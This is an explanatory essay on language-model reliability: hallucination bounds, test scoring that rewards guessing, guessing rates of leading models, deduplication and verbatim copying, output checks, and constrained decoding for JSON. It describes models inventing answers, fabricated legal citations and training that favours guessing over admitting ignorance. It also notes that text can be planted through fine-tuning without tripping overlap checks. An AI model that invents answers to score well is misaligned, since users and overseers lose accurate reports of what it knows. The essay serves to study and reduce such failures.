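Both bounds assume error-free training text. The earlier one also assumes that documents are independent, that each contains at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. These assumptions fail in practice, but that doesn't prevent hallucination in real models, since errors in the training text and unfamiliar prompts should lead to more falsehoods.

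A more important limitation is that the bounds depend on facts that appear only once. Most books and articles appear in many places, so the theory doesn't explain why a model would invent titles. Yet models have invented many references, including legal cases that some lawyers were fined $5,000 for citing. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store every title, which a better network could fix.

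*Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework defines a "fact" as anything the source of the training text might state, and has no ordinary notion of truth. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even a true one.

The strongest reply to the bounds is that nobody has to use a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made it less so.

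Adding text might help here, although removing it cannot. The later bound counts only questions that the training text answers, so it would be lower if the text more often admitted ignorance about obscure people. But those admissions would have to match the gaps in the model's knowledge, which a developer can measure only once the model exists. This makes the behaviour easier to teach in post-training. Without such teaching, models tend to invent answers when they lack knowledge, as Rathi and Radford's models did when trained without medical text.

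A developer can also let the model look up facts while it runs. Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports this even if the database contains only facts from the training text, because looking them up helps with facts the model was trained on but did not retain.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training does not automatically teach a model to admit ignorance. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. A developer who picks the version with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit.

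"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model in each question that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it should have before answering. If t is 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 9. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

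Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt this rule. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination would not be enough, because a model that guesses would still score higher on all the others.

This argument is based on incentives, not on an experiment that trained models under different scoring rules. It is plausible, though, and applies even more directly to reinforcement learning. If the scorer rewards only correct answers, training itself favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

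### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. When it introduced the test, it argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages laboratories to build models that attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the first round, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

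The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company calculates how often each model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The table combines rates from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

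| Model | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

A rate of 59% is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, about 24% of its responses are wrong.

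Knowing more facts is also separate from guessing less. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share on the company's page. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or more than two thirds of those it did not get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon that rate was 11%, which with its net score of 54 implies about 59% correct and only 5% wrong. Its net score put it first on the test, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in October, although Google was then offering it only to selected users.

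The wide range between models suggests that a finished model need not guess whenever it lacks an answer. We cannot tell from this test which stage of training makes the difference, because the models differ in pretraining text, size and post-training, and their developers do not publish enough detail to separate the effects.

Comparing successive models from one developer provides a better clue. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. If new pretraining text had mainly filled gaps in the model's knowledge, accuracy should have risen more. Post-training is therefore the likelier cause, but this remains an inference without a comparison of the base models. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions from the test in between,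 so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse again.

Artificial Analysis now counts guessing as 5% of the score in its overall ranking of models, and accuracy on the same test as 10%. Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of change to mainstream tests, although a correct guess still raises the accuracy part.

### Why removing duplicates reduces copying

Developers want models to remember facts but not to reproduce whole passages or pictures from the training data, because copying can infringe copyright or expose personal information. A common precaution is to remove duplicates. If a passage appears 50 times in the corpus, training penalises the model 50 times for failing to predict it exactly, so memorising it lowers the total penalty much more than memorising a passage that appears once.

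OpenAI tested this on DALL·E 2, the image generator whose training data it also filtered for explicit pictures. Earlier versions sometimes reproduced training pictures. The company generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data, sorted the images by similarity to the original pictures, and inspected the closest matches by hand. It found a few hundred copies, less than 1% of the total. Almost all were simple graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the same drawing of a clock might appear many times, showing a different hour each time.

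OpenAI sorted the pictures into clusters of similar ones and looked for duplicates only within each cluster, because comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of pictures would have taken too much computing. On a small sample, this method found 85% of the duplicate pairs with 1,024 clusters. The missed pairs were split between clusters, so OpenAI repeated the sorting five times with different cluster boundaries, which raised the share to 97%.

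This removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI worried that the model would get worse, since pictures of a clock at different hours might help it learn to draw the time, but human judges slightly preferred the model trained without the duplicates. That model produced no copies for the same 50,000 captions, even when OpenAI compared each image with the whole training set. This is strong evidence for captions of this kind, though a test of this size can't rule out a true rate of up to about one copy in 17,000.

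Duplicate removal was less successful for another image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying* (2023) found that the model still reproduced some training pictures, and that the copies came from groups of pictures with very similar captions. Two pictures can look different enough to pass a duplicate check while their captions are similar enough to act as a repeated prompt.

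Language models also copy text from their training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, from 2021, reports that when a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote without a prompt, more than 1% of its tokens belonged to memorised passages. The model was much smaller than its 350-gigabyte training set, so it cannot have stored everything. The researchers looked for duplicates in two ways. They searched for strings that repeat exactly, which finds a paragraph that many different pages share, and they compared whole documents for a large overlap, which finds pages that differ only in a few words.

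### Completing passages that are no longer in the corpus

If duplicates cause copying, a developer might expect to stop a model from reproducing a passage by deleting every copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this in four steps:

1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
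2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly.
3. They deleted those 50-token passages from the corpus wherever they occurred.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained and repeated the test on the deleted passages.

Larger models had memorised more. The smallest model, with roughly 350 million parameters, completed 76,648 passages in the second step, while one with 2.8 billion parameters completed 175,813 from the same text.

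After the deletion, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. The deletion worked well given that it removed only 0.05% of the corpus. But a developer who had promised that the model could no longer reproduce these passages would have been wrong about tens of thousands of them.

Liu and colleagues then tried stricter filters. Developers usually decide whether a text is in a corpus by looking for a shared run of tokens, so requiring a shorter run makes the filter stricter. Deleting every stretch of text that shared ten consecutive tokens with a memorised passage removed about 1.6% of the corpus. Shortening the run to five tokens removed 31%, and the new model still completed about 1% of the passages.

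Near-duplicates explain most of the completions that survived the weaker filters. One genealogy website uses the same sentences for every surname, asking where the family came from and what its coat of arms looks like. If the developer deletes the passage about the McSweeneys, the model still learns the template from pages like the one about the Ragsdales and takes the name from the prompt. Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates of every randomly chosen passage they checked.

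General ability explains more of the passages that survived the strictest filter. Many of them continued an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals, and a model that can count can finish such a list without having seen it. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model of up to 2.8 billion parameters recreated a distinctive passage without a near-duplicate or a pattern to follow.

The 40% figure overstates the danger to authors, because much of what models memorise is standard text that nobody needs to protect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, found many software licences and similar boilerplate among the memorised passages. But the passages that survived the weaker filters in the original experiment also included famous quotations. A much-quoted poem could survive deletion in the same way, because other pages contain it misquoted,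 with different line breaks or in pieces.

Copying can also be deliberate. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts that shared no long run of tokens with a recent article, and the models could then complete the article almost exactly. Larger models generally did this better. Someone could therefore plant a passage in training data without the usual overlap test detecting it, so finding no overlap does not prove that a model cannot reproduce a text.

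### What an output check adds

Methods for making a model forget a text try to imitate the ideal of retraining it without that text. Even after such retraining, models still produced many of the same completions, so Liu and colleagues warn that forgetting methods alone may not stop a model from producing a particular passage.

A program that compares each reply with a collection of protected texts can block a copy whether the model memorised it, assembled it from near-duplicates or found it in a search result. An exact comparison would miss a copy with different capitalisation or a few changed words, so the check has to tolerate small differences. In their own tests, Liu and colleagues used one measure that ignores capitalisation and another that counts how many characters or tokens must change to turn one text into the other.

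The developer also has to decide how long a match must be before the program blocks it. A five-word limit would block ordinary phrases, while a 500-word limit would let most poems through. The check protects only texts in the developer's collection, so covering everyone's private information would require a complete list of their personal details, which would itself be a serious risk.

Removing duplicates is still worthwhile when a company has such a check. It leaves fewer copies for the check to catch, and it keeps working when someone downloads the model and runs it without the check.

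### Giving invalid tokens a probability of zero

Software that processes a model's replies often needs them in an exact format. A common format is JSON, a notation for data with named fields. The developer writes a schema listing the fields and the kinds of value each may contain.

Training on valid examples can make format errors rare but not impossible, and small risks add up over a long reply. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking the format, a 500-token reply fails about 5% of the time.

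Constrained decoding eliminates these errors as the model generates its reply. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply and sets the probability of all others to zero. Suppose a schema for sorting email allows only two replies, {"spam": true} and {"spam": false}. The model has written everything up to the colon, and the middle column shows its next-token probabilities.

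| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| probably | 40% | 0% |
| true | 30% | 75% |
| yes | 20% | 0% |
| false | 10% | 25% |

The program rules out "probably" and "yes", then divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.4. After "true" or "false", it allows only the closing bracket, then only the end of the text. Every finished reply is therefore valid, however badly the model was trained. Unlike the classifier in guided decoding, the grammar determines with certainty what is allowed at each step.

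*Think Inside the JSON* (2025) distinguishes constrained generation from relying on the model to choose the right format, and describes constrained generation as guaranteeing complete adherence. Its drawbacks are a more complicated setup and a slight delay. OpenAI made the method widely available in 2024 under the name Structured Outputs. Developers supply a schema, and OpenAI assures them that the replies will conform to it.

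Results without such a guarantee have been much less reliable. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites StructEval, a 2025 test of 18 formats, on which OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged only about 76. Newer models should do better, but better training can only make errors rarer, not rule them out.

The guarantee depends on the software that enforces it, which may not support every feature that real schemas use, such as optional fields, nested lists and limits on length. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on roughly 10,000 real-world schemas. It measured separately how many schemas each system could handle and how often the output complied, and found both strengths and limitations. A reply can also reach its maximum length before the last bracket, which leaves it incomplete even though every token was allowed.

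Within those limits, a system can meet a format requirement for every prompt, because a program can check from the text so far whether a valid ending is still possible. No program can check in this way whether a sentence is true. People who download a model also have little reason to remove the constraint, since they usually want valid output as much as the developer does.

### Valid replies with wrong contents

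A reply in a valid format can still be wrong. In the email example, the constraint ensures that the answer is "true" or "false", but not that it is correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* therefore scores the values in each field as well as the format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) also records format and correctness separately for small models, using artificial tasks with known answers.

Enforcing a format can make the contents worse. *The Structured Output Benchmark* cites a 2024 finding that simple constrained decoding makes a model favour replies that fit the format but are poorer in meaning. One reason is that blocking tokens one at a time can leave the model with only awkward continuations. The benchmark also cites evidence that asking for structured formats weakens a model's reasoning. A developer can reduce this problem by letting the model reason in ordinary text first and applying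 the constraint only to the final answer.

A strict format can also conflict with truthfulness. If a schema requires a birthday as a day and a month, a model that would otherwise have answered "I don't know" has to invent a date. The schema needs a value that means "unknown", and the model must have learned when to use it.
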